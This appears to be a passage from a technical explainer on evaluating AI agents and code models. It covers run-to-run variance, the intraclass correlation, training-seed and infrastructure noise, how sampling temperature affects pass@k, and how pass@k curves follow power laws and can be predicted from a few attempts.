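Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of runs on the same task to find the first token at which they differed. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B with the same scaffold, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. The runs diverged later at temperature 0, but still within the first 1% of the attempt.

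Once two attempts differ, the model is continuing two different texts. Each new token depends on everything before it, including the results of any commands the agent has run, so the attempts can diverge further.

One of the study's examples comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The task was to change its Paginator class, which divides long lists into pages, so that a program could loop over the pages directly. Two runs of Qwen3-32B with nano-agent at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file whose location it had assumed. It was the right file, but the agent put the new code in the wrong place, which caused a syntax error. In the second run, the agent searched a whole directory,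 found the right place for the code and passed.

The paper describes this as a butterfly effect, in which the small difference in wording led to the failure. This is plausible, but two runs can't establish it. Many later tokens also differed, and the first agent could still have succeeded after its narrower search. A direct test would restart the model many times from each of the two phrases and compare the success rates.

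They also expect results to vary more on longer tasks, because small differences have more time to grow, but their experiment doesn't test this. Pass/fail scoring also limits the effect, because the variance of one attempt is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, however different the attempts look. Once two attempts are effectively independent, further divergence between them doesn't add variance. Longer tasks would make scores noisier only if they brought more success probabilities close to 0.5.

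### An agent with steadier results

A stronger agent on a different benchmark gave nearly the same result every time. Aggarwal and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, which tests computer use rather than coding. The agent looks at screenshots and operates desktop programs with a mouse and keyboard.

Astra completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. Its pass@1 was therefore 87.2%, its pass@5 88.0% and its pass^5 84.0%. Four extra attempts added 0.8 points, compared with 18.5 points for DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified.

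Astra took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 rounds of actions in five runs of the same task, cleaning up movie titles in a spreadsheet. In the longest run, it entered formulas row by row, while in the shortest it filled the whole column with one formula. All five runs passed. Differences between runs affect the score only when some of the runs fail, so early differences are weak evidence that an agent is unreliable.

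The agent's consistency also depended on the set-up. The researchers repeated the experiment with a faster system that returned screenshots within milliseconds, sometimes before the program on screen had finished responding. Pass@1 barely changed, at 86.8%, but pass@5 rose to 90.0%, and the number of tasks with mixed results rose from two to five.

Despite this consistency, Astra's overall score, which includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, had a standard deviation of 1.8 points in both set-ups, as high as that of the noisiest configuration in Bjarnason's study. With the standard system, four runs scored 91.6% and one scored 87.6%. Each of the 50 tasks is worth 2 points, so two extra failures account for the entire difference. If the same proportion of tasks were equally unsteady on a 500-task benchmark, the standard deviation would be about 0.4 points. Comparing two agents' consistency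 by standard deviation therefore requires benchmarks of the same size.

### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose a measure that doesn't depend on the number of tasks in this way. The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is common in medicine and psychology as a test of whether repeated measurements agree. For agents, it is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks:

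ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

The between-task variance is the variance of the success probability p across tasks, and the within-task variance is the average of p(1 − p). The ICC is 1 if an agent always passes some tasks and always fails the others, and 0 if every task has p = 0.5, because the tasks then don't differ. In the two-group benchmark, where p is 0.9 or 0.1, the between-task variance is 0.16 and the within-task variance is 0.09, so the ICC is 0.64.

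For the coding results above, the ranges for v imply an ICC of 0.56 to 0.67 for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym and 0.69 to 0.77 for Devstral-2 with nano-agent. Astra's five OSWorld runs give about 0.93. Mustahsan and colleagues adopt the conventional guidelines, which rate values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate and higher values as good.

Their own data come from question answering. They ran language models 64 times per question on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from several documents, and GAIA, whose questions call for reasoning and tools such as web search. On 50 FRAMES questions, GPT-5 with web search scored 77% and GPT-4o with web search scored 64%. GPT-5 had the lower ICC, at 0.50 against 0.74, so higher accuracy did not mean more consistent answers in this case.

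The ICC can also mislead, because it depends on how much an agent's success rate differs between tasks as well as on how much its results vary between runs of the same task. On the 26 questions in GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly with an ICC of 0.30, while GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with an ICC of 0.63. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was far more consistent, but their figures imply a within-task variance of about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5. The standard deviation of the score between runs would then be about 4 percentage points for GPT-4o and about 6 for GPT-5. GPT-4o's results varied less because it nearly always failed, and its ICC was low because its success rates differed so little between questions.

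A reliable ICC estimate also needs many attempts per question. GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest level was 0.43 when calculated from two attempts per question and 0.30 from 64. The paper's formula calculates between-task variance from each task's observed success rate, so it counts some of the random variation in those rates as differences between tasks. This error shrinks with more attempts. In the paper's tests, the ICC settled after 8 to 16 attempts on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest. An ICC from three or four runs would overstate an agent's consistency.

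### Variation between training runs

All the experiments above rerun the same trained model. When researchers test a new training method, scores also vary with the training seed.

*Beyond Pass@k* measured how much scores change between identical runs for Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The researchers trained it with four kinds of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Base-RLVR rewards every correct program. Pass@k-RLVR generates programs in groups and credits a program only if removing it would change whether the group succeeds. PKPO, the method of Walder and Karkhanis, averages that kind of credit over many possible groups. JPlag-RLVR rewards correct programs and adds a bonus when the programs in a group differ.

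The researchers used each method to train five models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and five on TACO, a set of harder competitive-programming problems. They evaluated the models with 200 attempts per problem. The table gives the standard deviation within each group of five models, in points.

| Training method | MBPP: pass@1 | MBPP: pass@10 | MBPP: pass@100 | TACO: pass@1 | TACO: pass@10 | TACO: pass@100 |
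|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-RLVR | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Pass@k-RLVR | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| PKPO | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| JPlag-RLVR | 7.5 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Giving each model more attempts did not reliably reduce the differences between training runs. On TACO, the spread for Pass@k-RLVR grew from 2.8 points at pass@1 to 4.6 at pass@100, while the spread for JPlag-RLVR fell. On MBPP, the spread fell clearly for three of the four methods. One likely reason is that average pass@100 was between 87% and 99%, which left less room for models to differ. These spreads are rough estimates because each comes from only five models, and those at pass@100 also include some sampling noise.

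Sampling more attempts from one model doesn't average out variation between training runs. If a training run happens to produce a weaker model, its success probabilities stay lower however many times the evaluator samples from it. Averaging out this variation requires training more models, which takes much more compute than running extra attempts.

In the paper's main comparison on MBPP, PKPO and Base-RLVR had almost the same pass@1 scores, 72.5% and 72.4%. Over the five training runs, however, PKPO averaged 79.0% and Base-RLVR 72.3%. This larger gap is also uncertain, because PKPO's models varied by 8 points.

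### Differences in computing resources

Two teams can also get different scores from the same model because their machines differ. Anthropic noticed this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents complete tasks through the command line. According to its article *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic's scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing system, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

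The benchmark recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Anthropic's system enforced this amount as a strict limit and shut down any task that exceeded it, even briefly. The leaderboard's system allowed short bursts above it. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit.

System errors fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources. The score hardly changed, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, because the extra memory was now helping the agent solve tasks. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of standard data-science packages. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit the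 task runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics they need from scratch and use much less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points, compared with the 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0. An increase of 1.54 points is about one standard deviation of a single run in Bjarnason's study. But a difference in resources shifts every run in the same direction, so repeating the benchmark on the same machines makes a team's score more precise without removing the gap with a team that has more memory. Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

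Anthropic's staff also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when its servers are busy, though they did not measure this. Running a benchmark on several days would average out such effects, which ten runs on one afternoon might all share.

The Terminal-Bench maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than needed, then chose settings that would not affect scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also corrected 19 tasks, some of which had unclear instructions or tests that gave inconsistent results.

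## How does sampling temperature affect the score?

Temperature changes each task's success probability p, and both pass@1 and pass@k depend on p. If z_i is the model's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, the chance of drawing that token is

P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

where the sum covers every possible token.

At a low temperature, repeated attempts tend to stay close to the model's most likely answer. If that answer is wrong, trying again rarely helps. A higher temperature makes the attempts vary more, so some may be correct even when the most likely answer is wrong. But it also introduces mistakes on tasks that the model would otherwise get right.

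Suppose a model at a low temperature always passes half of a benchmark's tasks and never passes the other half, and that at a high temperature each attempt at any task passes with probability 0.4.

| Attempts per task | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 64% |
| 5 | 50% | 92% |

The low temperature is 10 points better with one attempt and 42 points worse with five.

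### Why the best temperature depends on k

The best temperature for a whole benchmark can change with k only because tasks respond to temperature differently. The usual explanation is that more attempts reward variety, but Jeong (2026) points out in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* that this is incomplete. For a single task, 1 − (1 − p)^k always rises with p, so the temperature with the highest p is best for every k. In the example above, the low temperature is never worse for the first half of the tasks, however many attempts the model gets, and the high temperature is always better for the second half.

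The two-group benchmark shows the effect with less extreme numbers. Suppose a higher temperature lowers p from 0.9 to 0.8 on the easy tasks and raises it from 0.1 to 0.15 on the hard ones. Pass@1 falls from 50% to 47.5%, but pass@5 rises from 70.5% to 77.8%. Pass@5 barely changes on the easy tasks, because five attempts at p = 0.8 include at least one pass more than 99.9% of the time. The slope of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k − 1), which at k = 5 is 3.3 for a task with p = 0.1 and 0.0005 for one with p = 0.9.

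The best temperature can fall as k grows. Jeong gives an example in which 20% of tasks have p = 0.7 − 0.6T and the other 80% have p = 0.2 + 0.6T, for temperatures T between 0 and 1. The best temperature is 1 for pass@1, 0.72 for pass@3 and close to 0.42 for very large k. At temperature 1, the larger group is easy (p = 0.8) and the smaller one is hard (p = 0.1), so extra attempts favor a lower temperature. Jeong proves that the best temperature can't fall as k grows if two conditions hold. Raising the temperature must always help low-p tasks more, or hurt them less, relative to their p, and each curve of pass@k against temperature must have a single peak. Real models aren't guaranteed to meet either condition, so how their best temperature changes with k has to be measured.

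### Measurements on code

In the best-known result, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a 679-million-parameter Codex model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They attributed the difference to higher temperatures producing more diverse samples.

*S* (2025), a later paper on test-time scaling for code generation, found a similar benefit. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.7 increased the chance that at least one of several programs was correct. Raising it to 0.95 brought no further gain, and some models, such as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, got worse.

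In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) report the most detailed measurements. They tested four open-weight models, the largest being GPT-OSS 20B, on LiveCodeBench (a set of programming-contest problems) and two benchmarks outside coding. For each model and question, they typically drew 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

Almost every question had a single best temperature, and p was lower on either side of it. At temperature 0, apart from variation caused by rounding and other outside factors, a model always gives the same answer, so p is either 1 or 0. If p is 1, raising the temperature can only lower it. If p is 0, raising the temperature increases it to a peak, after which it falls as the output turns into nonsense. For many fairly easy questions, p was 0 at temperature 0 but peaked just above that temperature, so a little randomness was enough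 to move the model away from a wrong answer.

No fixed temperature was best for every k. At some values of k, each one scored about 10% lower (relative) than the best possible mix of temperatures. Choosing a separate temperature for each k recovered most of that loss. Orly and colleagues explain this by showing that temperature matters mainly for tasks that need roughly k attempts. At any reasonable temperature, much easier tasks are almost certain to be solved and much harder ones are almost certain to fail. By their criterion, the tasks that matter at k = 10 have a per-attempt success probability p between about 0.016 and 0.27.

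Another option is to spread the attempts over several temperatures. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) compared 1,024 attempts per problem at temperature 0.6 with a pool of 1,024 attempts at each of 12 temperatures, plus one at temperature 0. They tested four small Qwen3 models. On LiveCodeBench, the share of problems solved was 4.0 to 7.4 percentage points higher with the pool, depending on the model. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 32.6% to 40.0%.

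The pool also had 12 times as many attempts, so the gain isn't due to temperature alone. As a check, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 13,312 attempts at one temperature and found no more valid solutions than with 1,024, but they used mathematics problems, not code. They also describe a mathematics problem that the model solved twice in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. If each attempt had a 2 in 1,024 chance of passing at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts at 0.9 would still fail 13.5% of the time, so this one case is weak evidence that a model can solve some problems only at certain temperatures.

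Orly's group found smaller benefits from mixing, partly because their comparison let the single temperature change with k. Suppose two hard tasks each have their own best temperature. Splitting the attempts between those temperatures gives each task half as many useful attempts. Splitting therefore beats a compromise temperature only if p at each task's best temperature is more than twice p at the compromise.

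Pass@1 can stay nearly constant even when temperature changes pass@k. In Wu's study, Qwen3-4B's average success rate was nearly the same at every temperature, even where the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts differed. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a newer study outside coding, tested four open-weight models on 1,094 knowledge questions at temperatures 0 and 1. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 points, and the models' ranking did not change.

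### Coding agents

Temperature had a much larger effect on one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten times per setting on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview with the nano-agent scaffold scored 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. The gap was wider with R2E-Gym, where it scored 34.4% and 19.2%. These are pass@1 scores, so a higher temperature can help even when the agent has only one attempt.

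Devstral-2's scores did not differ significantly between temperatures 0.2 and 0. With nano-agent it scored 63.5% at 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, and with R2E-Gym it scored 34.9% and 35.4%. But 0.2 is a low temperature, so we can't infer from this how Devstral-2 would do at 1.0. Qwen3-32B scored 16.4% at both 0.6 and 0 with nano-agent. With R2E-Gym it scored 23.9% at 0.6 and 22.3% at 0. That difference is about two standard errors, which is only suggestive given that there are six such comparisons.

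Bjarnason's group concludes that random exploration improves DeepSWE-preview's problem-solving. The model may instead work best under the conditions it was trained in. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own sampled attempts, so always taking the most likely token may lead it into situations it rarely encountered in training. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it compared only two temperatures and didn't vary the training.

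Low temperatures don't make retries useless for agents either, since Devstral-2's 24.9-point rise from pass@1 to pass@5 came at temperature 0.

### Models with a fixed temperature

Many current models don't let users choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit it. Both models decide when and how much to reason, and developers control the depth with an "effort" setting. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, which covers an earlier model in the series, states that the temperature must be 1.0 or unset. Anthropic had already introduced a similar restriction with Claude Opus 4.7, though its November 2026 release notes indicate that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other values.

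OpenAI's reasoning models have had similar limits. Microsoft lists temperature as unsupported for those it hosts on Azure, its cloud service. In *GPT-5 models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an error message saying that only the default value of 1 is allowed. Turning a model's reasoning off can lift this limit. GPT-5.2, for example, accepts a temperature if its reasoning effort is "none", according to a table compiled by users in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*.

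For these models, an evaluator can't use a low temperature for pass@1 and a higher one for pass@100, so both scores come from the vendor's setting. Evaluators can now tune temperature mostly on open-weight models, which they can run on their own machines, and on some older commercial ones. The effort setting isn't a direct substitute because it changes how long the model reasons as well as what it writes.

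### Choosing a temperature fairly

An evaluator who tries several temperatures on the test tasks and reports the best score tends to overstate the model's performance. If three temperatures are equally good and the evaluator runs the two-group benchmark once at each, the best of the three scores will be about 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, or 1.1 points. With 200 attempts per task, picking the best score inflates pass@1 by less than 0.1 points. The chosen temperature may also happen to suit these particular tasks, and more attempts don't remove that bias.

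Chen's group chose Codex's temperatures on HumanEval, the same benchmark it used to report scores. For the rival models, it reported the best result from three temperatures for GPT-Neo and from two for GPT-J. With 200 attempts per problem, random variation between attempts probably added little to the scores, but the models were not tuned equally.

Choosing a separate temperature for each k also makes pass@1 and pass@100 harder to compare. If pass@1 is measured at temperature 0.2 and pass@100 at 0.8, the difference between them reflects both the 99 extra attempts and the change in temperature, and no single temperature achieves both scores.

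One remedy is to choose the temperature on other tasks. To test how similar those tasks need to be, Orly and colleagues changed the mix of easy and hard questions, chose temperatures for the altered mix and scored them on the original one. Even with the most distorted mixes, about 90% of the chosen temperatures lost less than 10% of the score. This is encouraging, but the altered mixes used the same questions as the original, so the result doesn't show that a temperature chosen on contest problems would suit bug fixes in a large codebase.

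Using one temperature for every model avoids tuning but can still be unfair. With R2E-Gym at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B scored 22.3% and DeepSWE-preview scored 19.2%. At the settings their developers suggest, DeepSWE-preview led with 34.4% to Qwen3-32B's 23.9%. An evaluator who tested both models only at temperature 0 would have concluded that DeepSWE-preview's extra training made it worse.

The same temperature can also produce different amounts of randomness in different models. If one model's raw token scores are all twice as large as another's, it needs twice the temperature to produce the same probabilities. Randomness also depends on top-k and top-p limits, which exclude unlikely tokens. Bjarnason's group used these limits for Qwen3-32B but listed none for DeepSWE-preview. Using each developer's recommended settings is a reasonable default for comparing models as people will use them,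 provided the evaluator reports those settings and the developer didn't tune them on the test tasks.

### Training a model to vary its attempts

Developers can also change how varied a model's attempts are through training. *Beyond Pass@k* examined this with JPlag, a plagiarism detector for code. JPlag compares the structure of two programs, so renaming variables hardly affects the result. The paper defined a model's diversity on a task as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of its programs.

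They applied the four training methods described earlier to three models on three sets of programming problems. For each method, the table shows the average change from the models' results before this training, over 2,745 comparisons. Changes in pass@k are in points, and diversity is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training method | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-RLVR | +9.5 | +11.5 | +10.6 | −0.05 |
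| Pass@k-RLVR | +4.5 | +11.3 | +12.4 | +0.12 |
| PKPO | +7.2 | +14.9 | +15.5 | +0.08 |
| JPlag-RLVR | +16.4 | +19.7 | +17.3 | +0.30 |

Base-RLVR, which rewards every correct program equally, made the programs slightly more alike on average. The two methods that reward group success increased diversity, although neither measures it. They gained less than Base-RLVR at pass@1 and more at pass@100. A higher temperature often has a similar effect. Jeong describes related work in which training for pass@k gives hard tasks extra weight and can conflict with improving pass@1.

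JPlag-RLVR is an exception to that pattern, because it had the largest gains at every k. It gives each program a bonus based on how much the group's diversity would fall without that program. On MBPP, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@1 from 79.1% to 90.0% and its pass@10 from 88.0% to 98.5%. The bonus may stop the model from settling too early on one way of solving a problem, so that training finds better ones. Scores also vary with the training seed, so the average over three models and three benchmarks is stronger evidence than this single result.

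Greater diversity doesn't raise pass@k by itself, since a model could write 100 very different programs that all fail. For any one task, diversity helps only if it raises the chance that an attempt is correct. Diversity scores are therefore useful for explaining a change in pass@k, but they can't replace pass@k.

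## Why do scores keep rising with more attempts, and can the rise be predicted?

An extra attempt adds to pass@k only on tasks where the first k attempts all fail and the new one passes. If attempts are independent and each passes with probability p, the chance of this on a given task is p(1 − p)^k. The expected gain from one more attempt is the average of this chance over all tasks, and it shrinks as k grows for any such agent. *SWE-Trail* (2026), a paper on collecting training data for coding agents, reports diminishing gains over five attempts per issue. How quickly the gains shrink depends on how p is distributed across the tasks.

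### How far scores rise

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) published the best-known measurements in *Large Language Monkeys*, using up to 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. On CodeContests, a set of competitive-programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B's score rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

"Large Language Monkeys" stopped at 250 attempts per issue on SWE-bench Lite, where every attempt is a full agent run. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. This comparison favors DeepSeek, the weaker model, because the benchmark's own tests picked out its successful attempts. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek solved 29.6% for about $11 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. All these models are now outdated,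 but later work on repeated sampling still uses the data.

More recent curves flatten on easy benchmarks and keep rising on harder ones. In *StoryCoder*, Jang, Han and Yoo (2026) tested three commercial models with plain repeated sampling. Going from five attempts to ten raised the average score from 92.0% to 92.7% on HumanEval, from 43.5% to 45.7% on LiveCodeBench and from 43.8% to 48.7% on problems from the contest site Codeforces.

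A curve can flatten while many problems remain unsolved. In the same study, Gemma 2 9B solved 63.8% of the HumanEval problems with five attempts and the same share with ten. Jang and colleagues generated the code at temperature 0.2, so the model probably gave much the same answer each time.

Agents on command-line tasks still gain a lot from retries. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave agents 32 attempts at each task in two such benchmarks. On the easier one, OpenThoughts-TBLite, the large open-weight model GLM-5.2 rose from 72.8% with one attempt to 92.0% with 32, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B rose from 42.0% to 85.0%. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with extra training for terminal work, rose from 55.1% to 84.0%, so its 13-point lead over Qwen3.5-9B disappeared by 32 attempts. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B still led Qwen3.5-9B after 32 attempts, 61.8%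 to 56.2%.

### Exponential for each task, a power law for the average

Brown's group found that a simple formula often fits these curves:

pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and benchmark, both negative for a curve that climbs toward 100%. The negative logarithm of pass@k then follows a power law, meaning that it shrinks by the same factor every time k doubles. When pass@k is close to 1, its negative logarithm is almost equal to 1 − pass@k, the unsolved share, so the unsolved share follows nearly the same law.

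*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is puzzling, because the failure rate on each task falls exponentially with more attempts, while the average across tasks falls much more slowly. If one attempt at a task passes with probability p, the chance of no pass after k attempts is (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2, that is 11% after 10 attempts, 1.2% after 20 and 0.01% after 40. A power law with exponent 1 that also gave 11% after 10 attempts would give 5.5% after 20 and 2.7% after 40.

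They first checked individual tasks in Brown's data on 128 mathematics problems and found the expected exponential curves. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because a curve calculated from a single count of passes is nearly exponential whatever the data.

Scores keep rising because of tasks that the model rarely solves in a single attempt, those with p close to zero. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved any task with p well above 1/k and failed any with p well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. The unsolved tasks are mostly those with p below 1% after 100 attempts and below 0.01% after 10,000. How quickly the score rises depends on how many tasks there are at each of these levels.

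The theorem makes this precise. Suppose that for small p, the density of tasks (the relative number of tasks near each value of p) is approximately C × p^(b − 1), where C and b are positive constants. Then, for large k,

−log(pass@k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which is just a fixed number for a given b. (This b is positive, so it is Brown's exponent with the sign reversed.) Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation for the unsolved share. When k is large and p is small, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the unsolved share is approximately

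∫ e^(−kp) × C × p^(b − 1) dp = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions. If the benchmark score follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must be proportional to p^(b − 1).

The density near zero is flat if b is 1, but tasks cluster there if b is below 1 and become sparse if b is above 1. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, or twice as many for b = 1 and four times for b = 0.5. Meir and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, so each halving would take nearly eight times as many attempts.

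Power laws are common in these data but not guaranteed. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, extends the theorem to the case where tasks become extremely rare as p approaches zero, and the unsolved share then falls faster than any power law. The same happens on the two-group benchmark, where no task has p below 0.1. Brown's group found that its formula fitted poorly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of formal proof problems.

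Schaeffer's group suggests two reasons why power laws turn up so often. Benchmark designers deliberately include tasks with a wide range of difficulty, and researchers may take more interest in results that show a clean law. The second would make power laws look more universal than they are.

### Why pass@1 can't predict the curve

The effect of the distribution is easiest to see on benchmarks with the same pass@1. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^k is 1/(k + 1), so

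pass@k = 1 − 1/(k + 1)

This gives 50% for pass@1 and 90% for pass@9. If every task instead has p = 0.5, pass@1 is still 50%, but pass@9 is 1 − 0.5^9, or 99.8%. The table shows three other distributions with the same pass@1.

| Success probabilities across tasks | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@9 | pass@99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 0.5 | 50% | 75.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
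| Crowded near 0 and 1 (b = 0.5) | 50% | 62.5% | 81.5% | 94.3% |
| Two-group benchmark (0.9 or 0.1) | 50% | 59.0% | 80.6% | 100.0% |
| Half certain, half impossible | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The first row has the highest score for every k. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for a given pass@1, any variation in p between tasks lowers pass@k for k of 2 or more. This is because a higher p helps little on easy tasks, which a few attempts would have solved anyway, and that small gain doesn't make up for the large loss from a lower p on hard tasks.

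The amount of variation between tasks doesn't determine the order of the other rows. The two-group benchmark varies more between tasks than the evenly spread one, with an intraclass correlation of 0.64 against 0.33, and has the lower pass@9. But from 24 attempts on it scores higher, because only the lowest values of p affect the score when there are many attempts, and this benchmark has no tasks with p near zero.

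Real agents with similar pass@1 scores can also have different curves. *CWE-bench* (2026) tests agents on 250 tasks in which they repair security weaknesses in software. Its four leading agents were within 3 points at pass@1, but their pass@4 ranged from 72.8% to 79.2%. GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and some but not all attempts on 44. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all four on 132 and some on 66, so it gained more from retries. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed some but not all attempts on 92 tasks, and it overtook Astra at pass@4 despite being 6.6 points behind at pass@1.

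A curve based on only a few attempts is easy to misread. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering, GPT-6 Astra solved 37.9% of game-development tasks on its first attempt, 58.6% within two and 62.1% within three. This steep rise and plateau partly reflect chance, because there were only 29 game tasks and the scores follow the order in which the attempts took place. Astra solved ten tasks on all three attempts and eight on one or two, so its average success rate per attempt was between 44% and 52%. The first attempt was therefore unlucky, and averaging over every possible order of the attempts would give a gentler curve.

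### Predicting the curve from a few attempts

An evaluator may want to know pass@1000 but can run only ten attempts per task. Kazdan and colleagues explain why the simplest way to predict it, log-log regression, often fails. In this method, the evaluator calculates pass@k for k up to 10, fits a straight line to the scores on logarithmic axes and extends it. Ordinary regression assumes independent points with equal noise, but pass@k estimates from the same attempts are neither independent nor equally noisy. The benchmark may also not follow a power law, or may follow one only at values of k far beyond the data.

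The last problem can cause large errors even without noise. Suppose the unsolved share is 0.6/k + 0.1/k^0.2. The first term is larger at small k but shrinks much faster than the second. On log-log axes, a straight line through the points for k = 1 and k = 10 predicts that 0.4% of tasks will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 2.6%, more than six times as high.

Kazdan's team found that regression sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%. As they write it, their regression fits a line to the logarithm of pass@k, which rises without limit. Brown's formula can't exceed 100% because it applies the power law to the negative logarithm of pass@k. Some of the failures may therefore come from the team's choice of regression rather than a weakness of power laws.

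Their alternative is to estimate how p varies between tasks and calculate pass@k from that. They assume that p follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. It can be flat, have a single peak, or pile up at one end or both. For a task with a given p, the number of passes follows a binomial distribution, as with repeated tosses of a biased coin. Combining the two gives the beta-binomial distribution, which is the probability of each possible number of passes on a task whose p is unknown. The evaluator finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, then predicts

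pass@k = 1 − β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails on a task where all the earlier ones failed. These chances rise toward 1 because the tasks still unsolved are increasingly the hard ones. If α and β are both 1, the distribution is flat and the formula reduces to 1 − 1/(k + 1). For large k, the unsolved share falls as a power law with exponent α.

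Schaeffer's group had already fitted distributions of this kind, but first sorted the tasks' observed success rates into bins. Kazdan's team found that this puts too many tasks near zero and makes the predicted pass@k too low. Fitting the counts directly avoids the bins and also works for tasks with no passes, because a count of zero is possible for any p below 1.

To test the method, they used small subsets of Brown's recorded attempts to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000, then compared the predictions with results from all 10,000 attempts per problem. Their predictions were generally the closest on both the programming and the mathematics problems. In a simulation of 64 tasks, with p spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an average of four attempts per task, the new method's typical error for pass@1000 was about 0.4 points, compared with 17 for the binned method. However, the simulation favors the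 new method because an even spread is itself a beta distribution.

The fit can be badly wrong when the true distribution has another shape. Suppose an evaluator makes two attempts at each task of the two-group benchmark. On average, 41% of tasks will have no passes, 18% one and 41% two. A beta-binomial with α = β = 0.28 matches these figures exactly, but it predicts a pass@100 of 86%, when the true value is almost 100%. The fitted distribution includes a tail of very hard tasks that the benchmark doesn't have. More attempts help only up to a point. Even if the evaluator knew every task's p exactly, the best-fitting beta distribution would still predict only about 97%. Kazdan's team acknowledges that, even with more attempts, the prediction need not approach the true pass@k if the beta distribution doesn't match the benchmark.

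### Spending more attempts on the hardest tasks

The tasks with the lowest p determine pass@k at large k, so Kazdan's team also changes how the evaluator allocates attempts. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest passes so far, with ties going to the task with the fewest attempts. Once a task passes, further attempts go to the tasks that are still unsolved. The beta-binomial fit remains valid with unequal numbers of attempts because the rule uses only results the evaluator has already seen.

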